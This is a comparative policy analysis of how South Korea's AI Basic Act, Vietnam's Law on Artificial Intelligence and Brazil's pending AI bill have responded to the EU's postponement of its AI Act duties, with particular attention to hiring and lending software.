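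Applicants may never learn that software ranked them, because the company owes its notice to users, and the obvious user is the employer who buys the software. An employer that builds its own tool may not owe anyone a notice. Kang described a bank that uses its own AI to screen loans and argues that it provides customers with loans, not AI. She said the wording leaves room for this argument, without saying that such a bank is exempt, and that applicants cannot contest a decision if they do not know AI was involved. The Federation of Korean Industries, the big-business lobby now called the Korea Economic Association, makes the opposite complaint. In October 2026 it proposed 19 changes to the rules and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as services for customers, according to the Busan Ilbo newspaper (2026). Employers cannot be sure which reading is right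 until the ministry settles the point.

Data protection law fills part of the gap. Since March 2024 it has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and refuse one that seriously affects them. The law does not help much when a recruiter makes the final choice from a ranked list.

### The pressure to retreat

Opposition to the Act began soon after parliament passed it. In February 2025, 65 experts formed a committee to study amendments. Asia Economy's report on the committee cited President Emmanuel Macron's complaint that regulation was making Europe fall behind on AI. Korean critics were using European doubts about the EU's AI Act well before the Commission proposed changing it.

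| Date | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Legislators propose deferring Articles 31 to 35 for three years | The standards bodies miss their deadline |
| August 2025 | | Crum reports that the Commission is considering a pause |
| 8 September 2025 | The ministry refuses to suspend the articles and plans a grace period on fines | |
| 29 October 2025 | The minister considers suspending investigations too | |
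| 12 November 2025 | The ministry sets the grace period on fines at a year or more | |
| 19 November 2025 | | The Commission proposes the delay |
| 30 December 2025 | Parliament amends the Act without deferring the duties | |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act takes effect, with fines and most investigations suspended | |
| 27 July 2026 | Parliament has several new amending bills before it | The AI Omnibus takes effect |

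Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party, then the largest party in parliament, proposed the April bill, which would have deferred the duties until January 2029. MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025) reports her argument that premature regulation could make the country miss its chance to become an AI power. Her bill would have deferred the articles on transparency, safety and high-impact AI, leaving little regulation in force.

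In September, the ministry rejected a call to suspend the law's regulatory provisions. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*, reported that the law would start on time, with a grace period for companies that might otherwise face fines. However, Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents as saying that the grace period would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

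At a parliamentary hearing on 29 October, Hwang pressed the issue again, citing an analysis by the American think tank ITIF. She asked for a suspension of about three years for start-ups, covering investigations as well as fines. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, replied that start-ups did feel pressure from investigations and that he was considering a suspension, according to Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. When the Act took effect, the grace period covered both investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

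The December amendment merged nine bills and mostly promotes AI. It provides for a new national AI research institute, more use of AI by public bodies and better access for people with disabilities (MLex, 2025). A later decree on the amendment proposed adding job seekers to the groups that policymakers should help, because they may not be able to afford advanced AI services (Shin & Kim, 2026). This addition would not protect job seekers from software that ranks them.

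Legislators introduced nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Ahn Se-jun (2026) surveys the amending bills and shows that they would move the law in different directions. One would extend the high-impact category to software that assigns work and manages staff after hiring. Another would make companies limit in advance what AI agents may do, and a third would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security. Two would ease or rearrange the labelling duties.

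The labelling bills resemble the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 more than the EU's retreat from it, and passing them would move South Korea closer to that Act. One bill would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction. The other would require developers to embed machine-readable marks and service providers to display visible labels. The EU's Act already exempts standard editing and divides these duties similarly.

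### Did South Korea follow the EU?

The ministry announced the grace period on fines in September 2025, so the Commission's proposal that November cannot have caused it. But reports of a possible pause in Brussels had appeared in August, and Korean officials may have had them in mind. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, written for the Stimson Center in Washington, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) names delays to the EU's Act as one reason for the grace period, along with Korean companies' requests for more time. She does not quote an official who gave that reason.

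The ministry's announcement of 12 November 2025 mentions the EU's Act only twice, for its national security exemption and its compute threshold, and does not discuss the EU's timetable. Hwang's published arguments in April and October were about competitiveness, and the only foreign authority reported in either case was American.

The two measures also differ in form. The EU moved the starting date and left enforcement of everything else alone, while South Korea kept the starting date and suspended enforcement of nearly everything, including transparency duties that the EU began to apply in August 2026. They share no date or length that would suggest copying. European influence is most likely in the suspension of investigations, since the ministry settled it around the time of the Commission's proposal, but Bae had raised it three weeks earlier.

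American pressure is a plausible common cause, though the evidence for it is limited. Yoo thought that refusing a moratorium left open the possibility of trade tensions with the United States. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the two governments promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in laws on digital services. The fact sheet mentions network usage fees and online platform rules, but not the AI Basic Act. The promise could matter later, because the Act's duty to appoint a domestic representative falls mainly on large foreign companies. For now, the Commerce Department's guide expresses little concern about the Act, describing it as flexible and distinct from the "more prescriptive EU model".

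Competition explains more of South Korea's move to soften its rules than imitation of the EU does. In September 2026 the minister, Bae, wrote that a leading country slowing down was quite different from a country slowing itself down while trying to catch up, though he also wanted brakes that work (Park Jong-jin, 2026). A government with this view had reason to soften its rules whether or not the EU did. Hwang had also asked for a much longer delay than the EU later adopted.

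### Too strict or too weak

Companies object mainly to uncertainty. In a Startup Alliance survey of 101 start-ups from December 2025, only 2% had a plan and were preparing for the Act. Lee adds that the Act applies to companies of every size, though small ones have no legal departments. These complaints have some support. Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. But the survey came before the Act and its final guidelines took effect, and the questions also suggest that some companies are trying to comply.

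Civil society groups think the Act protects too few people. Lee reports that the national human rights commission warned that the decree's vagueness would create loopholes. Human rights lawyers gave her the clearest example of the problem. When xAI's Grok chatbot turned ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026, the Act offered victims only a label on the image and a small fine for leaving it off. Other Korean laws punish making and viewing sexual deepfakes, but they mostly target individuals, while the EU's AI Omnibus bans the systems that make them.

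Min, a privacy lawyer, goes further and calls the Act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". He points to the small fines, the high compute threshold and a rule that excuses a company using someone else's AI if the developer has already met its duties. He expected the grace period to last several years.

His criticism of the fines is hard to rebut. The EU's ceiling for high-risk AI is more than 800 times higher, even before the percentage of turnover applies. The ministry can also order a company to correct or stop a violation, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), and an order to withdraw a product could cost the company far more than 30 million won. But the maximum fine for ignoring an order is also 30 million won, so a large company could treat the fine as a modest expense.

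Amazon Web Services took a more favourable view, presenting the year of guidance before penalties as a reference for other regulators (Shim, 2026). As a cloud company, it has an interest in light enforcement, and the approach has not yet been properly tested because nobody knows how companies will behave once fines are possible.

### The decision due in January 2027

The grace period reaches its one-year minimum in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend the period, according to the Electronic Times (2026). The government had not announced a decision. The federation argues that the government should not impose fines until the criteria are clear, because a company that builds its systems around provisional rules may have to rebuild them. The ministry's notice on the duties of high-impact operators was still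 unfinished.

The argument is strongest for companies unsure whether their AI is high-impact. For most breaches of the high-impact duties, the ministry must first issue an order and can fine only a company that disobeys it. But it can fine a company directly for failing to tell users about the AI, so a maker of ranking software that wrongly concluded its product was not high-impact could be fined for not telling them. It could easily avoid that risk by telling users anyway. Lee opposes a general extension and would rather phase in enforcement, with higher fines.

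The government seems to intend to keep the Act. On 6 November it adopted a framework that puts the Act and existing laws at the centre of AI legislation and reserves new laws for gaps such as defence, Seoul Shinmun reported. Extending the suspension of fines would still be a retreat in practice, and this time the EU's new dates are public. If ministers suspended fines for high-impact AI until 2 December 2027, when the EU's hiring rules begin, that would be good evidence that South Korea was following the EU. An extension until the new guidelines are ready would suggest that the reason was South Korea's own shortage of criteria.

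## Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

South Korea had decided to go easy on enforcement before the EU proposed any delay. Vietnam's National Assembly, by contrast, passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, three weeks after the European Commission proposed the delay, and set earlier starting dates than the government's September draft. The law took effect on 1 March 2026. Its duties for high-risk systems apply from March 2027, nine months before the EU's.

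*NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, from the state news service VietnamPlus, reports that the law's safeguards for high-risk AI drew on the EU and South Korea, and its incentives for industry on Japan. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, from the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes many of the law's concepts as "lifted" from the EU's AI Act. That description fits the drafts better than the final text.

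### From the September draft to the law

Vietnam had put a few AI rules into a law on the digital technology industry, passed in June 2025. In late August the government asked the Ministry of Science and Technology for a separate AI law, and the ministry published a draft about a month later. Two lawyers writing for the privacy association IAPP (2025) said the ministry had rushed it out. They found that it had four risk levels like the EU's, duties for general-purpose models and fines tied to worldwide revenue. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a version dated 6 October, kept most of this structure. The final text, published in English translation on the government's news portal as VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is much shorter.

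| Subject | Drafts of September and October 2025 | Law of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high, medium and low | High, medium and low, with a separate list of prohibited acts |
| Social scoring and mass face databases | Prohibited | Not mentioned |
| General-purpose models | Documentation for all, testing and incident reports for the riskiest | No specific duties |
| Training data for high-risk systems | Representative, with measures to reduce bias | Of good quality within the provider's technical capacity, and suited to the purpose |
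| People affected by a high-risk decision | Could ask for an explanation of it | Can get general information on how the system works |
| Fines | A share of worldwide revenue for serious violations by large organisations | Left to the government |
| Start of high-risk duties | July 2027, with existing systems given until 2029 | March 2026, with existing systems given until 2027 |

Vietnam's law keeps the EU's division of duties between providers and deployers. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, govern its data, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and step in. It also needs a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements, before anyone uses the system. The deployer has to use the system for its intended purpose and make sure people can still step in. Both must deal with serious incidents. The duties to mark AI-generated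 images, audio and video also resemble the EU's.

The final law omits several limits on the state's use of AI that appeared in the first draft. The September draft prohibited police from using live biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions, according to the law firm DFDL's *Vietnam* (2025). That ban had been removed by 6 October, and the bans on social scoring and on building face databases from scraped images were removed later. The final list of prohibited acts focuses on deception, exploiting vulnerable groups and spreading falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Data protection law still forbids unlawful collection of images, but public authorities in Vietnam do not face the specific bans that apply to those in the EU.

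Parts of the law have no counterpart in the EU's Act. If a surgical robot injures a patient even though the hospital followed every rule, the hospital must pay compensation first and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer, subject to any contract between them. The hospital avoids liability only if the patient caused the harm deliberately or the cause was an event such as a natural disaster. The law also creates a national AI fund and requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure, according to a list that the prime minister will issue.

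### Why Vietnam did not wait

Officials gave two reasons for hurrying. *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2025) described the law as an "urgent requirement" to carry out resolutions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. *Bill lays legal groundwork for responsible AI development* (2025), from the state news agency VNA, presented it as critical to keep the country from falling behind competitors. Trần (2025), a company adviser commenting on the October draft for FPT Software, had recently written in *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* that AI development in Vietnam was very slow compared with other countries in the region, which could as easily be an argument for lighter rules.

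The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the bill to deputies on 21 November 2025, two days after the Commission proposed its delay. The Commission's argument for waiting until standards and guidelines were ready applied more strongly to Vietnam, which had far fewer of both. No deputy is known to have raised this argument, though state media coverage is an incomplete record of their group discussions. Nam Anh (2025) reports in *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* that many deputies still wanted changes the day before the vote, including on the protection of vulnerable groups. The next day, 429 of the 434 deputies voted in favour.

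The law's content also suggests that Vietnam was not imitating the EU. The bill still had an "unacceptable" risk level on 21 November, according to VietNamNet, so parliament removed it in the three weeks after the Commission's announcement. But the Commission had left the EU's bans and its rules for general-purpose models unchanged, and had proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which Vietnam brought forward. Domestic objections, or a wish for a short framework law, explain the cuts better than the Commission's proposal does.

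### When the duties start

The September draft would have started Vietnam's high-risk duties 11 months after the EU's original date of August 2026, so Vietnamese regulators could have watched the EU apply its rules first. Vietnam and the EU then changed their timetables, and Vietnam's duties now start before the EU's.

The law gave systems already in use on 1 March 2026 another 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. New systems were supposed to comply from the start, but nobody could tell which ones were high-risk until the prime minister issued the official list on 30 June. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows that the list took effect on 15 August and extended the transition to newer systems. Systems in use before that date have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in the same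 three sectors. Systems launched in the six months after 15 August have until 1 March 2027 in every sector.

The EU exempts AI systems already lawfully on sale when its duties begin. Vietnam does not, so its law also covers existing software that approves loans without a bank officer.

| When a bank starts using the software | Must comply in Vietnam | Must comply in the EU, if first sold there at the same time |
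|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | By 1 September 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| October 2026 | By 1 March 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| October 2027 | Before use | Only after a significant change in design |
| January 2028 | Before use | Before sale |

For surgical robots the gap is longer, because the EU's duties for AI in medical devices now begin in August 2028.

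Vietnam's duties take effect sooner than the EU's but cover less. Its list of high-risk systems has 46 entries, 25 of which concern aviation or airports. *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, notes that many entries apply only if the AI acts without human review. The entry on lending covers software that makes the final decision alone, on loans above a threshold that the central bank sets. The EU's Act covers software that checks individuals' creditworthiness even when a bank employee makes the decision. A Vietnamese bank can therefore keep its software out of the high-risk category by having an officer approve each loan, which may encourage officers to approve the software's decisions without reviewing them.

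### Software that ranks job applicants

Recruitment was among the high-risk sectors in the first public draft of the law, according to MLex's *Vietnam releases draft AI law for public comment* (2025). An early version of the official list also had a broad category for systems that affect human rights, according to *AI Law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* in the police newspaper CAND. The final list has no entry on hiring or employment, though it covers software that ranks school pupils if the ranking counts officially. The government has not published a reason for the omission. The list may just reflect which ministries proposed entries, since 31 of the 46 fall under transport.

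A company that sells ranking software must still classify it before use. Software that only sorts CVs for a recruiter is probably low-risk, because medium-risk systems are those that could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. If so, the company has no duty to test for bias, keep technical files or tell applicants about the ranking. It must answer to the authorities only if there are signs that the software violates the law or has affected someone's rights. If the product also interviews applicants through a chatbot, it is probably medium-risk. The company must then prepare a classification file, notify the ministry and design the chatbot so that applicants know it is a machine.

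State employers may face one more requirement. An agency that uses AI with a significant impact on human rights or social equality in public administration must write an impact assessment and normally publish it, even if the system is not on the list. This might apply to software that ranks candidates for civil service posts. Vietnam now requires less of private employers than South Korea, whose list includes hiring, and much less than the EU will from December 2027. The prime minister can add recruitment to Vietnam's list without going back to parliament.

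### Assessing a system without standards

The two main texts that fill in the law's details are the prime minister's list and Decree 142, which has been in force since 1 May 2026. The decree specifies what a classification file must contain and accepts equivalent international technical documentation. It also requires a preliminary report within 72 hours of an urgent incident and within five working days of other serious ones. But Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) noted in June that companies still had no guidance on methods for assessing conformity. The ministry had also neither launched the online portal through which companies must file their notifications nor announced a formal alternative.

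A provider must follow technical standards only "where there are" any, and otherwise assesses its system against the general duties in the law. In March 2026 Vietnam had no set of national technical standards for AI, and few independent organisations had the expertise to assess AI, according to *Cơ chế đánh giá sự phù hợp đối với hệ thống AI* (Đào, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Foreign Trade University in Hanoi. Two months later the law firm VCI Legal could not tell which organisations, if any, were licensed to assess AI (*Vietnam's New AI Decree 142*, 2026).

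How much the missing standards matter depends on who does the assessment. Providers may assess 40 of the 46 listed types themselves, including driverless vehicles and automated air traffic control, which may be checked separately under transport safety law. The maker of the lending software is one of these providers, so it has to decide for itself whether its data are good enough. Nothing official specifies how large an error rate or a gap between men's and women's approvals is too large. But the law requires only the quality that is within the company's technical capacity, so almost any documented effort might pass. This softer wording makes it easier for companies to comply without standards, but gives borrowers less protection.

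The other six must have outside certification. Four of these automate decisions on ethnic or religious policy, such as stopping a family's benefits on suspicion of fraud. Another is large-scale biometric identification in public-interest lawsuits. The last is a type of surgical robot that adjusts its own treatment settings without a clinician confirming each change. If a hospital was already using such a robot when the list took effect, the manufacturer has until September 2027 to get a certificate from a body that the Vietnamese authorities have registered or recognised. A foreign manufacturer also needs a branch or representative in the country by then. After that, nobody may lawfully use the robot without the certificate.

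The robot is the clearest case in which the EU's retreat has made a Vietnamese duty harder to meet. Under the EU's original timetable, its AI duties for medical devices would have started on 2 August 2027, a month before the Vietnamese deadline. A manufacturer selling in both markets could then have shown Vietnamese officials a recent European assessment covering the robot's AI. Because the EU postponed those duties, the manufacturer can leave that work until 2028.

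Even so, a European certificate would not have been enough. The October draft had a full article on recognising foreign assessments, with conditions and a published list of approved countries. The final law only encourages cooperation on recognition, and Đào and colleagues count the lack of guidance on it among the law's weaknesses. European harmonised standards also carry no legal presumption of conformity in Vietnam. They would have given companies and assessors a detailed method for testing data and managing risks, but not a licensed assessor or a working portal. They would also have helped little with most of the aviation entries, because the EU regulates AI in aircraft mainly through its aviation safety law.

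Đào and colleagues recommend adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a Vietnamese standard, partly because it would help exporters. It is a management standard, so it would help more with the lender's paperwork than with safety-testing the robot. The law also promises small firms free model files, self-assessment tools and help with the cost of assessment, and good templates could partly fill the role of a standard. Most of Vietnam's difficulty comes from its own choice to set deadlines before it had standards and assessors, though the EU's delay also removed the most obvious substitute for them.

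### Complaints about vagueness

Lawyers criticised both the draft and the final law. DFDL noted that the September draft defined an "AI system" without mentioning AI. The final law corrected that, but Baker McKenzie (2026) still found "many discrepancies and vague issues", even though its terms resemble the EU's. *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, published on the commentary site The Shiv, listed what companies lacked, including a certification procedure, applicable technical standards and the format for marking AI-generated content.

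The government replied that it had deliberately written a framework law. *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the ministry's journal VJST, described the bill as flexible enough to adapt to rapid changes in the technology. After the law took effect, Tran Van Son of the ministry's digital technology institute defended its risk-based method in the newspaper Lao Dong. The report, *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*, presents self-assessment and later inspection as a balance between control and innovation.

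This answer is reasonable for the list, which ministers can revise as uses change. Decrees also gave businesses a second chance to be heard, and MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that the final version of Decree 142 loosened the reporting deadlines. But flexibility is a poor reason for leaving out the assessment method, which companies need before the deadline and cannot infer from the law. The decree came two months after the law took effect, and VCI Legal points out that the decree's marking and labelling duties applied without a grace period. The decree also left open how the requirement to have a branch or representative in Vietnam applies to foreign companies that supply their AI only online.

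## Brazil's AI bill

In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill modelled partly on the EU's AI Act, but the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had still not voted on it by early December 2026. The EU changed its rules in the meantime. The bill imposes no duties yet, so no one in Brazil has to follow rules based on the EU's earlier version. Its opponents have an easier task than critics of the Korean and Vietnamese laws, which have already passed, because they only need to keep the bill from coming to a vote.

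### What the Senate passed

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, after a committee of jurists had studied earlier Brazilian bills and foreign laws. Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's memo, describes the bill as largely inspired by European legislation. The Senate approved an amended version on 10 December 2024. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record, lists four senators who opposed it.

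*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) is the most detailed account in English. It describes the text that a Senate committee approved five days before the final vote. Zanatta and Rielli's think tank, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the jurists' draft and campaigned for the bill, so their praise for it is not neutral.

The bill follows the EU in banning some uses of AI and putting heavy duties on high-risk ones. It bans harmful manipulation, using people's personality or past to predict whether they will commit crimes, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people. The EU has similar bans, though its ban on social scoring also covers companies. The bill also bans autonomous weapons, while the EU's Act leaves out military uses. It bans AI that enables people to make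 child sexual abuse material too, which the EU did not do until 19 months later, in the AI Omnibus.

The bill's high-risk list resembles the EU's Annex III, covering hiring, education, essential services, courts, policing and border control. The bill also lists self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis, which the EU regulates through its product laws.

The bill would give people more rights than the EU's Act does. Anyone would have the right to know when they are dealing with AI, whatever the system's risk level. People affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a person review it. Of these three rights, the EU's Act provides only the explanation and leaves the other two to the GDPR. Brazil's own data protection law does not require a human reviewer. Trade secrets limit the right to an explanation, and all three rights depend on what is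 technically possible.

Several other parts of the bill owe little to Brussels:

| Subject | EU's AI Act | Senate's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the effect on people's rights | Public bodies and a few private users, such as lenders | Developers or users of any high-risk system |
| Compensation for harm | No rules | Consumer law or the civil code, depending on the case |
| Supervision | National authorities and the AI Office | Existing sector regulators under one coordinator |
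| Training on copyrighted work | Developers publish a summary and respect opt-outs | Developers must also pay |
| Highest fine for high-risk breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | R$50 million or 2% of revenue |

The figures for fines come from *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, a guide by the compliance company FairNow, and match those in Brazil's data protection law.

Dannemann's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024) lists the differing liability regimes among the bill's main points. The 2023 draft would have made companies strictly liable for harm from high-risk systems, so victims would not have had to prove fault. The Senate's version leaves consumers under the existing consumer code, which already imposes strict liability. In other cases, courts would have to consider how autonomous and risky the system was. The EU has no equivalent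 because the Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

The supervisory system, known as SIA, replaced an earlier plan for a single AI authority. The telecoms, health and aviation regulators and the central bank would each oversee AI in their own sectors. The data protection authority would coordinate them and regulate activities that have no regulator of their own. In *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025), Data Privacy Brasil asks whether regulating those activities would conflict with the authority's task of setting general guidelines for the sector regulators.

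### Software that ranks job applicants

The high-risk list covers recruiting, screening and evaluating candidates, and decisions on promotion and dismissal. The maker of software that ranks applicants would have to document it, test its reliability, log its operation and take measures against discriminatory bias. Depending on their roles, the maker or the employer would also write an algorithmic impact assessment covering the risks and benefits for applicants' rights, the measures to reduce those risks and how well the measures work. Companies could choose their own method, so they would not need European technical standards.

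Under the bill, a rejected job applicant could demand a free explanation in plain language, contest the ranking and ask for a person to review it. South Korea's Act gives applicants none of these rights directly, and Vietnam's list does not include hiring.

However, the Senate weakened the 2023 draft's requirement that companies classify their own systems before selling them. According to DataGuidance, the committee made this preliminary assessment compulsory only for general-purpose and generative AI. Hiring software would still be high-risk, but its maker would not have to record that classification. In *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, asked the Chamber to restore the requirement. It argued that this would not hold back innovation, because the bill already exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

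### The cuts of 2024

Most of the known cuts to the bill date from late 2024, almost a year before the Commission proposed its delay. In late November the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli attribute these cuts to requests from the National Confederation of Industries (CNI). Data Privacy Brasil supported the revised text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) but regretted the setbacks for workers.

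The bill drew almost 200 amendments, according to *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) in the left-wing newspaper Brasil de Fato. At least three sought to take internet platforms off the high-risk list, according to the Senado Federal record of the rapporteur's opinion, and the committee removed social media algorithms from the list. Brasil de Fato named Google, Meta and the CNI as opponents of the bill. A commentary in the newspaper also accused the government of helping to dismantle the proposal days after President Lula had called for AI governance at the G20 summit.

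The industry lost on some points. Gomes rejected amendments that would have deleted the copyright chapter and the remaining provisions on work. Well-known artists, including Chico Buarque and Caetano Veloso, had signed a letter to senators supporting copyright rules.

### Two years in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber in March 2025. A special committee took it up, chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the rapporteur, who drafts the text for a vote. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings until September, then a report and a committee vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September. The committee was still touring the country in November, when Carneiro and Fernandes, in *Informação Técnica*, summarised a regional seminar in Goiânia for the committee's members.

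The government then sent Congress a companion bill to set up SIA, probably because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose bills that create federal agencies. In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected both bills on the Chamber's agenda but warned that a law meant to give companies certainty might instead create uncertainty if deputies left the text unchanged.

On 9 June the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. He said that Ribeiro had not finished his report, that other business was blocking the agenda and that the Chamber needed an understanding with the Senate, which must vote again on any changes (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

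The elections ended with a presidential runoff on 25 October, and the bill did not advance. At the start of that month, 37 other bills were attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 3 December Ribeiro presented Brazil as a global reference on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026). He is not known to have published a draft of his report.

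The delay may last well into 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a Senate bill remains pending when a new Congress takes office in February, but the special committee ends with the old Congress. The new Chamber may therefore need another committee and rapporteur.

### Whether the EU's delay mattered

The EU's postponement let the bill's critics argue that Brazil would be adopting duties the EU had not yet applied itself. Lobbyists have probably made this argument in private, but no leading deputy is known to have given it as a reason for waiting. Motta's reasons in June were all domestic. The Chamber's hearings ended seven weeks before the Commission proposed the postponement, so witnesses could only have cited reports that Brussels was considering a pause.

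There is also no sign that anyone weakened the text in response. The latest full public version is still the Senate's, from 2024. Ribeiro argued in June 2026 for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests a law that leaves more to later regulation, but such a law could be stricter or looser than the Senate's.

The election calendar better explains the July 2026 postponement, and it had delayed the same bill before. In July 2024 the chair of the Senate committee, Carlos Viana, put off a vote and wanted to wait until after that October's local elections, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial para depois* (2024). The Senate passed the bill two months after those elections. In 2026, however, more than five weeks passed after the runoff without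 a vote in the Chamber, so elections cannot be the whole explanation.

The copyright dispute probably accounts for part of the rest. The bill would make AI developers pay for the works they train on, and in November *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described this as unresolved in the Chamber. Experts and officials at a debate in August wanted to protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). They had no European rule to copy, because the EU's Act does not require payment.

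Industry lobbying shaped the Senate's text, and there is no reason to think it stopped in the Chamber. But industry did not simply oppose the bill. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, called for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights.

The EU's retreat can affect a pending bill more easily than an existing law, even if it has had little influence so far. A bill does not become law unless parliament acts, whereas many former colonies kept section 377 by doing nothing. The retreat's influence on a bill is also harder to detect, because a delay leaves no amendment to compare with the EU's.

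If Ribeiro or a successor publishes a report, it could show whether Brazil is following the EU. Lighter paperwork for firms with fewer than 750 employees, or an exemption for systems already on sale, would suggest the influence of the AI Omnibus. A later start would be weaker evidence, because the Senate's text already allows two years before most duties apply. If Congress passes it in 2027, the hiring rules will start in 2029, more than a year after the EU's. Brazil does not risk its access to the EU market by waiting, because its adequacy decision covers only data protection.

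### The digital markets bill and American pressure

The United States put pressure on Brazil over its technology policy in 2025. In July President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social networks. That month the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil that covered digital trade, among other issues. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or digital markets rules.

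President Lula's government sent Congress a digital markets bill in September 2025. Like the EU's Digital Markets Act, it aims to stop the largest platforms from using their position to shut out competitors. The EU imposes much the same duties on every company it designates, whereas Brazil's competition authority, Cade, would choose duties for each company. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the government cites Germany, Japan and Britain as examples. Because the bill has several models, it would lose less if one of those governments weakened its own rules.

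The bill's scope shrank before the Chamber voted. *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers* (Silva, 2026) reported in August that new combined criteria would cover fewer companies, despite a revenue threshold of R$50 billion (about $10 billion). American pressure may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it caused the change. The largest American platforms would probably meet almost any combined criteria for size and market power, so smaller companies were the most likely to escape.

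The Chamber passed the bill on 3 December 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Deputies rejected four amendments that would have weakened it. One would have let Cade designate a company only after convicting it of breaking competition law, and another would have given Congress the final say on each designation.

That vote makes it hard to blame American pressure for the AI bill's delay. Deputies who feared Washington's reaction would have had more reason to shelve the digital markets bill, which targets the largest platforms, than the AI bill, which covers every Brazilian employer and bank. The comparison is imperfect because the AI bill's copyright payments would also fall heavily on American companies. Still, the digital markets bill had a finished text and a rapporteur ready to defend it, and the AI bill apparently had neither.

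### What applies in the meantime

Brazil's electoral court moved faster than Congress. In 2024 it banned deepfakes from election campaigns and required labels on other AI-generated campaign material. Startupi described the court's demands on companies for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe. But the court's authority covers only elections, so its rules don't protect borrowers or job applicants.

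Deputies have also advanced narrower bills. On 23 June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on consumers' rights (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI and let them ask a person to review automated decisions, for example on credit. The bill also provides for audits against discrimination. In August the same committee approved a bill that would explicitly apply data protection rules to data used by AI (Gazeta Digital, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*, 2026). Neither is law yet. If both pass, Brazil could end up with much of the AI bill's protection for consumers but little of its protection for workers.

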